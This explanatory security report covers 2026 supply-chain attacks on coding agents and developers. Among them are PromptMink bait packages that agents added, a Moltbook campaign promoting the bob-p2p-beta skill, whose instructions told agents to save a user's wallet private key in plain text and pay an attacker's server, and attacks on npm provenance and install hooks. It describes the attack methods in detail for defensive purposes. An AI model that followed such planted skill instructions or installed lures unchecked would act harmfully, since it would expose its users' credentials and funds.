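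A reviewer could have spotted some warning signs without running the code. The README of @validate-sdk/v2 still contained a question from the AI model that helped the attackers write it, about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit". In February 2026 the package grew from about 5 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes because the attackers had moved the payload into an executable file, and a data validation tool has no obvious need for that much space.

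On 28 February 2026, the bait reached openpaw-graveyard, an npm package containing an autonomous crypto trading agent. A commit listing Claude Opus as co-author added the bait, @solana-launchpad/sdk, which brought in @validate-sdk/v2. The Hacker News traces the same chain of three packages. The commit added the bait rather than the malware itself, although Pezo's title says that Claude added malware. The co-author line doesn't show whether Claude found the package on its own or the user asked for it. Pezo gives no figures for victims or stolen money.

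### Do lures work better on agents than on people?

ReversingLabs says that Famous Chollima's packages have been more successful at tricking coding agents than humans. It found two cases where the PromptMink packages were used. One was openpaw-graveyard, and the other was Zora, a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In January 2026 Zora wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. ReversingLabs gives no figure for people who chose the bait without an agent.

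Two cases are too few for a comparison, and these two were unusually easy to find because Claude's name was in a public commit and Zora described its choice in a public post. A developer who installed the bait by hand in a private project would have left no such trace. Pezo also argues that the boastful READMEs suggest the attackers were targeting agents, but a convincing README attracts people too. ReversingLabs offers a tool that warns agents about bad packages, so it has an interest in the claim.

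A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same tasks and search results, with the malicious artifact listed in random order among genuine alternatives. Researchers would then count how often each group chose it. The comparison would need several models and harnesses, and developers who cared about the project. It should include developers working with an agent, since many people now write code that way. Researchers could use real-world data instead if they knew how often people and agents had seen the malicious artifact without choosing it.

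Agents are plausibly easier than humans to lure into choosing a malicious package, but nobody has tested this properly. The closest existing comparison covers packages with known security flaws, not packages built to steal. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project). When agents added or updated a dependency, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for humans. But agents added or updated about one dependency per pull request and humans about six, so the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work. The paper also warns that the tasks may not match.

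### When one agent recommends a skill to another

Posts on Moltbook can enter an agent's context without its user asking for them each time. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that an OpenClaw agent works through a checklist at set intervals, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. A user who signs up for Moltbook adds a task to that checklist telling the agent to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. Those posts can include a stranger's praise for a skill.

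In *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, Somalkar and Regalado (2026), who work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, describe a scammer who used this route. An account called BobVonNeumann posed as an agent on Moltbook and promoted bob-p2p-beta, a ClawHub skill that was supposed to let agents buy services from one another. The same publisher also had an apparently harmless image generation skill, possibly to build trust. bob-p2p-beta instructed agents to save the private key of the user's Solana wallet in a plain text file, buy a token called BOB, and pay through a server the scammer controlled. Blockchain records show that the token's creator had funded that server's wallet.

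An agent checking whether the *Bob P2P* skill suited its task might not have noticed a problem. According to the scan results on the skill's ClawHub page, the code matched the stated purpose, and a tool that makes payments does need a wallet key. ClawHub still rated the skill suspicious, partly because the skill stored the key in plain text.

The setup instructions also gave a GitHub address under Anthropic's name, although the skill had no evident link to the company. The scammer may have wanted to benefit from Anthropic's reputation, or a model may have made up the address. Claude Opus 4.5 often made a similar mistake in tests by Spira and colleagues, naming Anthropic as the owner of unrelated projects.

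It is not clear that the scam caught many agents. In SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, Regalado says the compromise spread from agent to agent through shared workflows, but gives no numbers. When Straiker published its report, all BOB tokens were worth a total of about $2,400. In April 2026, ClawHub showed about 1,700 downloads of the skill, no stars and one install, although it counts only installs by logged-in users.

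Recommendations from agents are easy to fake. About 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook belonged to 17,000 people, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. A security flaw also exposed the tokens that identify the agents, so an outsider could have changed or deleted their posts. Ten agents praising a skill may all belong to one person, so a team should give their praise no more weight than an advertisement.

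### A selection procedure for teams

Before adding anything, an agent should check whether the programming language's standard library or a package already in the project can do the job. If neither can, three checks cover most of the attacks above, though each has gaps that the others only partly fill.

1. Keep an approved list. The agent may install only the packages and skills on the list, and only from the registries the team has named. This stops invented names, lookalikes and recommendations from Moltbook, because none of them would be on the list. It does not help when an attacker takes over a package that is already approved, as happened with axios. It also fails if someone approves a bait package after reading only its own code. For skills, the team should pin the reviewed version.

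2. Look up the age and publisher of anything that is not on the list. A script should get the exact name, the date of first publication and the publisher's account from the registry, and a person should compare them with the project's own website. This exposes most newly registered names. But @solana-launchpad/sdk was about five months old when the commit of 28 February added it, and an attacker who takes over an old account gets its age as well. A cooldown has a similar weakness. It would have kept out the newest version of @validate-sdk/v2, but the older versions stole files too. Provenance checks can add to this evidence.

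3. Review every new dependency, including the transitive ones. The manifest of openpaw-graveyard needed to name only the bait. A lock file, which records every package that the package manager selected, would also have shown @validate-sdk/v2. The reviewer should compare the lock file before and after each change and look up every new name. This has to include routine updates, because the PromptMink attackers could send a new payload package to existing users just by updating the bait. The review can still miss code hidden in an executable, and reviewers get tired. Earlier research cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages.

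The amount of review work depends on how often agents add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents, 2,128 additions in all. At that rate, a person could easily look at each one. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents in the same collection of pull requests. They covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference, so teams should measure the rate in their own projects before deciding how many reviewers they need.

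The team should not leave these checks to the model. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that security instructions in the prompt helped only with the dangers they mentioned. When the prompt told OpenAI's Codex models to examine names and sources, their detection of a hidden registry setting rose from 0% to as much as 93%, but they still installed a version with a known vulnerability. A script that checked the name, source and version before every installation closed most of the gap. That script might still have allowed @solana-launchpad/sdk, because the name was correct and the package did come from npm. To catch it, someone would also have had to check the package's dependencies.

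## Checking who published an artifact, and what that check proves

Checking a package's name and registry doesn't show whether the right people released it. When attackers took over the axios maintainer's npm account, their malicious versions had the correct name and came from the correct registry and account. Signatures and provenance attestations (signed records of which source code and build produced a file) are stronger evidence, but attackers have also published malware with valid ones.

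### Who signs, and what a verifier compares

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain private key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. npm signs the name, version and hash of every package version it accepts, so users can detect changes made after the upload, for example by a mirror. But npm signs whatever an authorised account uploads, including malware.

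Trusted publishing limits which builds can upload a package. Projects that release packages from an automated build used to store a long-lived npm token there, and anyone who stole the token could publish from anywhere. With trusted publishing, the maintainer instead tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may release the package. A workflow is a file of steps that GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, runs. During a release, GitHub gives the build a short-lived identity token that names the repository, workflow and branch. npm accepts the upload if these match the maintainer's settings.

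The build can use the same kind of token to sign a provenance attestation. It creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key, along with the identity token, to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the repository and workflow. The build then signs the attestation and discards the private key, and a public log records the signature. Because no person signs anything, the signature identifies a build rather than a developer.

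A verifier makes four comparisons:

1. The hash of the downloaded file against the hash in the attestation.
2. The signature against the certificate, and the certificate against Sigstore's own keys.
3. The time in the public log against the period when the certificate was valid.
4. The repository and workflow in the certificate against the ones the user expects.

npm's signature audit can handle the first three, but the user has to know which repository is the right one. The fake Paperclip package on PyPI shows why this matters. Its attacker used trusted publishing from a repository they controlled, so the recorded identity was accurate but gave no reason to trust the package.

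### Axios: the missing attestation

The axios project normally released its current versions from a GitHub workflow, with attestations. The malicious version 1.14.1, published on 31 March 2026, had no attestation and no matching release in the project's repository. The attackers controlled an npm account but not the build, so they could upload a package but not get the build's signature for it.

Trusted publishing did not stop the upload, because a package can have a trusted publisher and still accept releases by other routes. Maintainers can close one of these routes by disallowing tokens in the package's settings. GitHub, which owns npm, is also restricting publishing for all maintainers. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) requires two-factor authentication for publishing from a maintainer's own computer and allows only "granular" stored tokens, which carry narrower rights.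 Two-factor authentication helps less if the attacker controls the computer where the maintainer logs in.

The missing attestation was a warning only to people who knew that axios releases usually had one. Many legitimate npm packages have none, so package managers install unattested versions by default. The package manager pnpm can be set to refuse a version with weaker publishing evidence than earlier versions had. Maintainers sometimes release by hand for good reasons, such as a broken build, so a missing attestation is a reason to hold a version back and ask why it is missing, but it doesn't prove an attack.

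### Reading a valid attestation on a malicious package

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm that spread through npm in April and May 2026. On 11 May, its operators published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The attestations for these versions were cryptographically valid, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets build security standards.

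TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) names the workflow and runs behind these releases. For version 1.161.12 of the package @tanstack/history, a reader checking the attestation would find the following:

| Field | Value | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| File | @tanstack/history 1.161.12 and its hash | The hash matches the download |
| Source repository | TanStack/router | The genuine repository |
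| Branch and commit | The main branch, after a maintainer merged a small configuration fix | A real change that a real maintainer accepted |
| Workflow | release.yml | The workflow TanStack normally releases from |
| Build run | 25691781302 | A real run on GitHub, which failed |

Only the last row looks wrong. TanStack's workflow skipped its publishing step when tests failed, yet npm received this package six seconds before the failed run ended. A verifier that checked only whether the signature was valid would miss this, because the attestation identifies the run but not the step that uploaded the file. The clue existed only because the attackers' code happened to break the tests, and Linsley thinks a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

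### How the malware used TanStack's identity

The attacker copied the TanStack repository on 10 May and proposed a change to it the next morning. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built proposed changes to measure their effect on package size. It used GitHub's pull_request_target trigger, which runs workflows in the context of the main repository without requiring approval, even when the change comes from a stranger. The attacker's code therefore ran there and planted altered files in the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages to speed up later builds.

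The workflow's author had tried to give untrusted code read-only permissions, but those permissions do not cover the cache. The attacker then made the proposal look empty and closed it. Almost eight hours later, maintainers merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow. That workflow restored the altered files from the cache. The malware in them read the identity token from the build machine's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm.

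The attackers did not need an npm token or a maintainer's account. Linsley points out that trusted publishing did not include a review of each release, so any code running in the workflow could get permission to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) adds that this permission covers every package tied to the repository.

Inspecting the packages would have exposed the attack. Each contained a script of about 2.3 megabytes that was not in the source code, and a new dependency on a GitHub address under TanStack's name. That address led to the attacker's code because GitHub stores a repository and its copies together, so a commit in a copy can be reached through the original's address. A reviewer who checked only the owner's name in the address would have approved the dependency.

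An outside researcher reported the malware about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, and npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the affected versions, so they stayed installable until npm removed them. The worm then infected more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Sharma reports in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that the attack also reached two OpenAI employee devices and that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from the company's internal code repositories.

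### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a file with a particular hash was signed under the identity of a particular build run, and it records the source commit the run started from. If the build service is secure, the attestation also proves which source and which build produced the file. A secure build service has to keep runs from influencing each other and keep its signing credentials away from the code it builds.

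SLSA's Build Level 3 requires this isolation. Several reports said the TanStack packages had valid Level 3 attestations, but the SLSA project disputes this because the build platform did not meet the standard. The objection is fair, since one run had changed another's cache and the malware could read the token. But the signature check gives the same result whether or not the platform meets the standard, so a user has to judge the platform separately.

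Even with a secure build service, an attestation doesn't prove that anyone authorised the source change. An attacker who steals a developer's GitHub login can add malicious code to the repository, and the normal workflow will build and sign it.

An attestation also doesn't prove that the code is harmless. In 2024 a maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils turned out to have added a backdoor. According to *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the root cause was that the previous maintainer had handed over control after a long pressure campaign. The new maintainer was authorised to make releases, so those releases would have passed a check of who published them. An attestation for one package also doesn't cover its dependencies, so a bait package like those in PromptMink could have an accurate attestation.

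Malicious releases with valid provenance kept appearing after May. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) covers ten such versions of one package in August, the same month that ChainDrop spread through validly attested releases. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case.

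### The Cursor marketplace: a genuine publisher and an altered file

A user can also receive malware when the publisher and its build are both secure. The Cursor editor's extension marketplace takes extensions from a public registry called Open VSX and serves copies from a cache. An attacker put the tampered Claude Code extension of 29 October in that cache.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that provides AI infrastructure. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding agents' sessions. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two breaches at Fireworks that month, and it is unclear which of them exposed the key. The attack then went as follows:

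1. The attacker used the key to copy the session records, most of them from 2025.
2. A few records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter some of the online tools that Cursor used, and found archived source code, customer support conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
3. With another credential from this internal data, the attacker wrote the altered extension directly to the marketplace cache.
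4. The cache served it from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions.

Cursor says its monitoring detected the intrusion before the attacker published the extension. If so, the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet revoked. Cursor says it last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked it.

Rojas (2026) notes in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the altered copies had Anthropic's real extension ID. A user who checked the name, publisher and version would have found nothing wrong. Open VSX never held the malicious files, and Microsoft confirmed that neither its own marketplace nor the npm version of Claude Code had distributed them. The failure was in Cursor's distribution channel, and Anthropic could not have prevented it by securing its own releases.

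Hall (2026) found in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the attacker had added code to the start of an otherwise normal extension. The code ran automatically as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the SSH key and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. The attempt to open a connection mostly failed because turning on the computer's SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Cursor's *Security notice* warns that uninstalling the extension may leave the key and the attacker's background scripts in place. The notice suggests finding the key by its label, but Hall recommends checking its fingerprint as well.

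Comparing the file's hash with the hash of the copy on Open VSX would have exposed the change. A signature from Anthropic would also have exposed it, if the editor had checked the signature before installation, because the attacker did not have Anthropic's signing keys. A signature from the marketplace would give less protection, since an attacker inside the marketplace might be able to get the altered file signed.

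### The npm flaw that let strangers become trusted publishers

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed SlugFest, a flaw in how npm recognised trusted publishers. Because npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, someone else could claim the name on GitHub if the owner had abandoned it, and then publish the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable.

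The 1,500 vulnerable packages had about 10 million downloads in total, according to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. That averages fewer than 7,000 per package, so most were probably little used. Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents come across such packages, but attackers have not necessarily taken over every vulnerable package.

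GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A trusted publishing setup now expires if nobody completes a release with it within 48 hours of its creation (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). Previously, an unused setup stayed valid, so whoever later held the repository's name could publish with it. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) says the change is meant to limit hijacks through reclaimed names. Maintainers should still delete setups they don't need before renaming or deleting a repository.

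A release from a reclaimed repository could carry a valid attestation with the repository name a user expected. GitHub attestations also include the repository's permanent ID, which a verifier can compare with the ID in earlier releases. But if a package had never used its trusted publishing setup, it may have no earlier attestation to compare with.

### Why provenance checks are still worth keeping

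After the attack, Linsley considered going back to short-lived npm tokens, with a person reviewing each release. Trusted publishing had removed the stored token, but it had also let malware publish 84 versions without human involvement. Requiring a person to approve each release may be safer than publishing automatically.

A project can require approval for each release and still use trusted publishing. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers both. GitHub can hold a release job until someone approves it, and npm can be set to accept uploads only from that job. Tests and builds should run in a separate job that cannot request an identity token. The approver still has to inspect the finished package, because malware in the build job could alter it before the release job uploads it.

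TanStack also fixed the weaknesses that let the attacker into the build. It removed the dangerous trigger pattern, cleared its caches and pinned the versions of outside build tools. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack later allowed only core maintainers to change workflows and tightened its rules for using the cache.

A provenance check forces attackers to do more work. Stealing the axios maintainer's account was enough to upload malware but not to produce a valid attestation. To produce one, the TanStack attacker had to find a flaw in the build and get malware to run inside it. If users ignored provenance because some attackers can pass the check, a stolen account would again be enough to publish a release that looks normal. Attestations also help after an attack, because they identify the build run that investigators need to examine. The check takes little effort once automated,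 but a team that treats a valid result as proof of safety may skip the checks that would have caught the TanStack malware.

### A procedure that combines the checks

A script should run these checks before an agent can install a new version, starting with the packages that the team's most sensitive systems use.

1. Verify the provenance. For each package, record the expected repository, its permanent ID, the release workflow and whether releases normally have attestations. Block any version that doesn't match, including one that has lost its attestation. Take the repository's address from the project's own website.

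2. Pin the hash. A lock file usually stores the hash of each package, and the package manager can refuse any file that differs. This keeps an agent on the reviewed version, provided that it installs in a mode that cannot rewrite the lock file. For editor extensions, the team can compare hashes from two independent sources or distribute a reviewed copy itself.

3. Compare the package with its source. Look for files, dependencies and install hooks that are not in the recorded commit, then compare the package with the previous release. Many projects compress or translate their code during the build, so an exact match may be impossible unless the team can repeat the build. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists release files that outsiders could not reproduce as a contributing factor in the XZ Utils attack. Even when exact comparison fails, a large unexplained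 script or a new dependency is easy to spot.

4. Raise an alert on unusual releases. Warning signs include a release with no matching version in the repository, a package from a failed build, and many packages updated within minutes. The alert should hold the version until a person has looked at it. Publishers should also get an alert for every release of their own packages and compare it with the releases they planned.

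The checks would have performed differently in the three main attacks:

| Check | Axios | TanStack | Cursor extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Catches it, because the usual attestation is missing | Misses it, unless someone examines the failed run | Depends on whether the editor checks a signature from the publisher |
| Pinned hash | Protects existing projects until they update | Protects existing projects until they update | Catches it if the team has the genuine file's hash |
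| Comparison with source | Finds the added dependency | Finds the extra script and dependency | Finds the added code by comparing with the Open VSX copy |
| Unusual release | Finds no matching release in the repository | Finds two versions of each package within minutes | Probably misses it, because the attacker altered cached copies of existing versions |

A skill that an agent copies directly from a repository has no separate build to verify, so these checks add little beyond pinning a reviewed commit and confirming who owns the repository. For packages, a cooldown gives other people time to find what these checks miss.

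## Packages that run code when installed or imported

A malicious package can do harm only when something runs its code. An agent that adds a package often gives that code several chances to run within minutes, during installation, at the first import and at each later use. In July 2026, npm began blocking most install-time execution by default. Attackers still use installation, and some have moved to import and later use.

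### What an npm install command sets off

Suppose an agent adds one package to a JavaScript project. The command leads to five steps:

1. Resolution. npm reads the manifest and lock file, asks the registry which versions exist, and picks one for the package and for each of its dependencies. Manifests often accept a range of versions, so npm may pick one that appeared minutes ago.
2. Download. npm fetches each package as a compressed archive and checks its hash.
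3. Unpacking. npm writes the files into the project's node_modules folder.
4. Install hooks. A package can have three: preinstall, install and postinstall. Before version 12, npm ran them for every package, including transitive dependencies.
5. Implicit native builds. Some packages contain C or C++ code that the machine has to compile. If a package has a build file called binding.gyp and no install command of its own, npm starts the build anyway, and the build file can run other commands.

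The first three steps normally run none of the package's code, so attackers have mostly relied on the fourth. According to the security company Aikido, attackers usually add a postinstall hook to a new version and often leave the real source code untouched. The hook downloads the payload, runs it and deletes itself. The victim never has to import the package. In the "Phantom Gyp" attacks, a small binding.gyp file served the same purpose without any declared hook (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Reviewers therefore have to look for that file as well as for hooks.

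Code can also run after installation, when a program imports the package. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* explains that code outside a function runs immediately on import, while code inside a function runs only when something calls it. Importing a package usually imports its dependencies too. A person might first use a package days after installing it, but an agent tends to run the tests straight after installing, so the gap may be seconds. There is no gap with npx, which downloads and runs a tool in one command.

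### Python: wheels and source archives

pip, Python's standard installer, has no equivalent of npm's install hooks, and what runs depends on the format of the download. A wheel is a ready-built archive that pip only has to unpack. A source archive needs building first, and the build code comes from the package's author and runs with the user's rights. pip may have to run some of it just to find out what the package depends on.

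Wheels protect a team from this risk only if it sets pip to refuse source archives, because attackers choose the format of their own packages. Some legitimate packages will then fail to install, and someone has to build those separately. The blogger Robert, who compared the defaults of several registries, considers the risk "neutralised in practice by wheels", which is reasonable for well-known packages because most of them offer wheels.

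A wheel can include a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts. Python executes any line in that file that begins with an import statement, so the package's code can run even if no program imports the package. Few packages need a .pth file, so a new one is worth inspecting.

| Moment | npm | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing versions | Normally no package code | A source archive may run build code |
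| Unpacking | No package code | No package code |
| Building | Install hooks and native builds, off by default since npm 12 | Build code from a source archive, nothing from a wheel |
| Starting the language | No package code | Code in a .pth file |
| First import | All code outside functions | All code outside functions |
| Later use | Code inside the functions that the program calls | Code inside the functions that the program calls |

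### What npm 12 blocks, and where it records approvals

Trusted publishing and attestations make it harder to publish a malicious package, but as pnpm (2025) pointed out, they don't stop anyone from installing one. npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, works on the installing side. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, three things that used to happen automatically now need permission:

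- running a dependency's install hooks or implicit native build
- fetching a dependency from a Git repository
- fetching a dependency as an archive from a web address outside the registry.

The Git rule also blocks a way of running code on the machines of users who had switched hooks off. GitHub explains that a Git dependency could include its own npm settings file that replaced the Git program. The rule would have blocked the GitHub dependency that attackers added to TanStack's packages in May. It may also help against a package that Endor Labs' *A new npm package for Web3 and MEV developers* described in November. The package itself was clean but pulled its payload from GitHub during installation, and a harmless package of the same name on npm made the dependency look routine.

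npm was late to this. By Robert's check of the registry's timestamps, pnpm switched off dependencies' hooks in version 10, on 7 January 2025, and Bun, another package manager, runs them only for packages on a project's trusted list. All this concerns dependencies. npm 12 still runs the project's own hooks, so an agent that clones a stranger's repository and runs the install command inside it still runs the stranger's hooks.

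npm's approve-scripts command allows a package's install hook, and deny-scripts blocks it permanently. npm records both decisions in the allowScripts field of package.json, the project's manifest, and GitHub advises teams to commit the file so that everyone uses the same list. The list can be short, because only about 2.2% of npm packages used install hooks, according to 2022 research cited in Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts*.

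Some of those packages are very popular, though. Gooding names the image library sharp, the database library better-sqlite3 and the browser automation tool Playwright among those that need approval. When npm blocks a hook, it prints a warning and the installation still succeeds, so a library that missed its native build fails only when the program tries to load it. Teams can turn on a strict setting that makes npm stop with an error instead.

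When approving hooks, reviewers can see which command each hook would run but not what that command does, so they have to open the script it names. A single command approves everything pending but keeps earlier denials. The dangerously-allow-all-scripts option overrides those denials too. Checkmarx warns that if attackers take over a package whose hooks a team has already approved, the new malicious hook will also run. Teams should review an approved package's hooks again at every update.

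### Why hooks still spread malware in August

On 11 July, three days after npm 12 came out, an attacker published version 8.14.0 of jscrambler with a preinstall hook that stole cloud credentials, wallet data and the configuration files of AI coding tools. npm 12 blocks this kind of hook, so the attack would have worked only on machines with an older npm, or where someone had approved the package or overridden the block. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) nevertheless says the malware bypassed npm's recent security improvements.

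On 28 August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a package with three separate triggers that all fired during installation. In *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, Daws (2026) reported that attackers were spreading the ChainDrop worm through a preinstall hook in Tensorlake's software development kit as late as October.

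The most likely explanation is that many machines still had an older npm. Most people get npm as part of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Gooding reported that when npm 12 came out, its developers were only hoping that the Node team would add it to Node 24 and Node 26. Otherwise, people would not get the new defaults until Node 27 unless they upgraded npm themselves.

It is unclear how many machines now run npm 12, and even less is known about agents and build systems. An agent uses whichever npm version is installed in its environment. Build systems often start from a container image that someone chose months ago, which includes the npm version from that time. A team can check with a script that reports the npm version inside every image and agent environment. Checking a developer's laptop isn't enough, because the agent may be working in a container with a different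 version.

Attackers also have little reason to stop using hooks, since a hook still works on machines that don't block it and does the attack no harm on those that do. Teams that cannot upgrade yet can set older versions of npm to ignore all hooks. From version 11.10.0, they can also set npm to refuse Git dependencies.

### The September worm that waited for ordinary use

MemOS is an open-source program that gives AI agents long-term memory. On 23 September 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of two of its packages, one on npm and one on PyPI. The npm package connects MemOS to the agent OpenClaw. Neither package used an install hook.

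The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the npm package ran its payload, a program called sckit, when OpenClaw's gateway started and again each time the agent looked something up in its memory. The Python package ran sckit as soon as a program imported the memos module. Blocking install hooks did not stop it, and a test that only installed the package would have shown nothing unusual.

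sckit searched for npm and PyPI tokens, GitHub and GitLab tokens, AWS and SSH keys, and credentials for services such as Slack and Stripe. Each memory lookup also passed the text of the user's prompt to the malware. Anyone checking the damage should therefore include secrets that users typed or pasted into the agent, even if those were never in a file.

According to Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, the attacker got the publishing tokens from MemOS's build by adding code to its GitHub workflows that captured the stored tokens just before a release. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) reports that the commits came from a maintainer's account, but how the attacker got write access is not confirmed.

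Most reports call sckit a worm because it contains functions for publishing infected npm and Python packages with stolen tokens, and a template for a GitHub workflow that would restart sckit after every change to a repository. But the researchers found no infected packages beyond these two and no public repository with the planted workflow, so there is no evidence that it spread by itself.

On npm, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so a machine that now has 0.1.24 may have run 0.1.23 earlier. The current lock file won't show this, but its Git history or installation logs might. On PyPI, the malicious version of MemoryOS was 2.0.34. Other signs of compromise are a running sckit process, a hidden .sckit folder in the npm package and workflows that nobody on the team added.

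### How far blocking hooks moves the attack

Like the MemOS attack, the npm package indexed-btree avoided hooks. It imitated a genuine library for keeping data in order, and hid malware in the function that stores an item, so the malware ran when a program first saved something. The attacker may have earned 109 ether, about €231,000, from the campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The malware finally deleted its own files and removed the trigger from the package's code, so an investigator who reads only the installed copy may find nothing. The original archive may survive in npm's local cache or in a company's mirror.

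Checkmarx, which reported the package, sees it as a sign that attackers are adapting to npm 12. The dates only partly support this, because the attacker first uploaded indexed-btree on 18 June, almost three weeks before npm 12 came out. GitHub announced the change in June, so the attacker could have been preparing for it. But running malware from ordinary library code is an old method, so the package may have nothing to do with npm 12.

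The three routes that npm 12 closes played a part in about 53% of the malicious npm attacks that JFrog, a security company, saw over a year (*JFrog's npm v12’s Biggest Security Change*), so nearly half would have worked even with those routes closed. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports a Databricks study of roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Attackers had added or changed install scripts in 78% of the compromised versions of legitimate packages, but in only 4% of the packages they created themselves. The 4% may understate how often those packages used install scripts, because a new package has no earlier version to compare with. The 78% covers months before and after npm 12, so it can't show whether attackers changed their methods in July.

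Based on the 78%, blocking hooks helps most with compromised packages, which were only 7% of the total but made up more than 99% of the recorded downloads. In the axios attack, for example, all the malicious code was in the hook of one added dependency. If that hook had been blocked, the files would have stayed on the disk without running.

Attackers who move their code from an install hook into the library reach fewer machines, because the malware no longer runs on those that install the package without using it. A worm also has to wait for someone to run the program before it can spread. But the malware is harder to find. An install hook is a line in the manifest that a script can find immediately, whereas malware in a library can be anywhere in thousands of lines. The malware may also run where there is more to steal, such as on a production server with access to customer data.

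Honest developers may make malware harder to detect. ReversingLabs quotes the security engineer Noelle Murata, who expects developers whose packages need extra files to switch to other installation methods, making legitimate packages look like malware. For example, a library might download a program the first time someone uses it.

Blocking install hooks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and would have stopped several of the largest attacks of 2026. But when an agent installs a package and runs the tests a moment later, blocking hooks mostly removes the first of two chances for malicious code to run, so the tests need the same restrictions as the installation.

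### A worked cooldown example

A cooldown, or waiting period before installing a new version, protects users from malware whether it runs on installation or on import, as long as the registry removes the malicious version before the wait ends. If the version stays up for T days and the user waits W days, the user can install it during the remaining T − W days, or not at all if W is larger.

| Malware | Time before removal | Days exposed after a 24-hour wait | Days exposed after a 7-day wait |
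|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in hours: MemoryOS on PyPI | Under a day | 0 | 0 |
| Caught in hours: the MemOS package on npm | Up to 5 days | Up to 4 | 0 |
| Caught in weeks: an invented case | 21 days | 20 | 14 |
| Caught in months: indexed-btree | Up to 96 days | Up to 95 | Up to 89 |

The first two rows are from the same attack. 林 reports that the malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. The company Socket had published a warning by 09:16 (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). PyPI quarantined MemoryOS the same day, but the malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News wrote about them, and Antipov confirmed their removal only on 28 September. A 24-hour wait might therefore have ended while the newest version on npm was still malicious, even though the warning came within seven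 hours of the first upload. A team can avoid this by also blocking versions that appear in public malware reports.

In the invented case of malware that survives for weeks, a 7-day wait removes a third of the exposure. PromptMink's first payload package, a real example of such malware, stayed on npm from September 2025 until 7 October. Against indexed-btree, the 7-day wait removes about 7% of the exposure and the 24-hour wait about 1%. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023, and no practical wait would have helped with the oldest of them.

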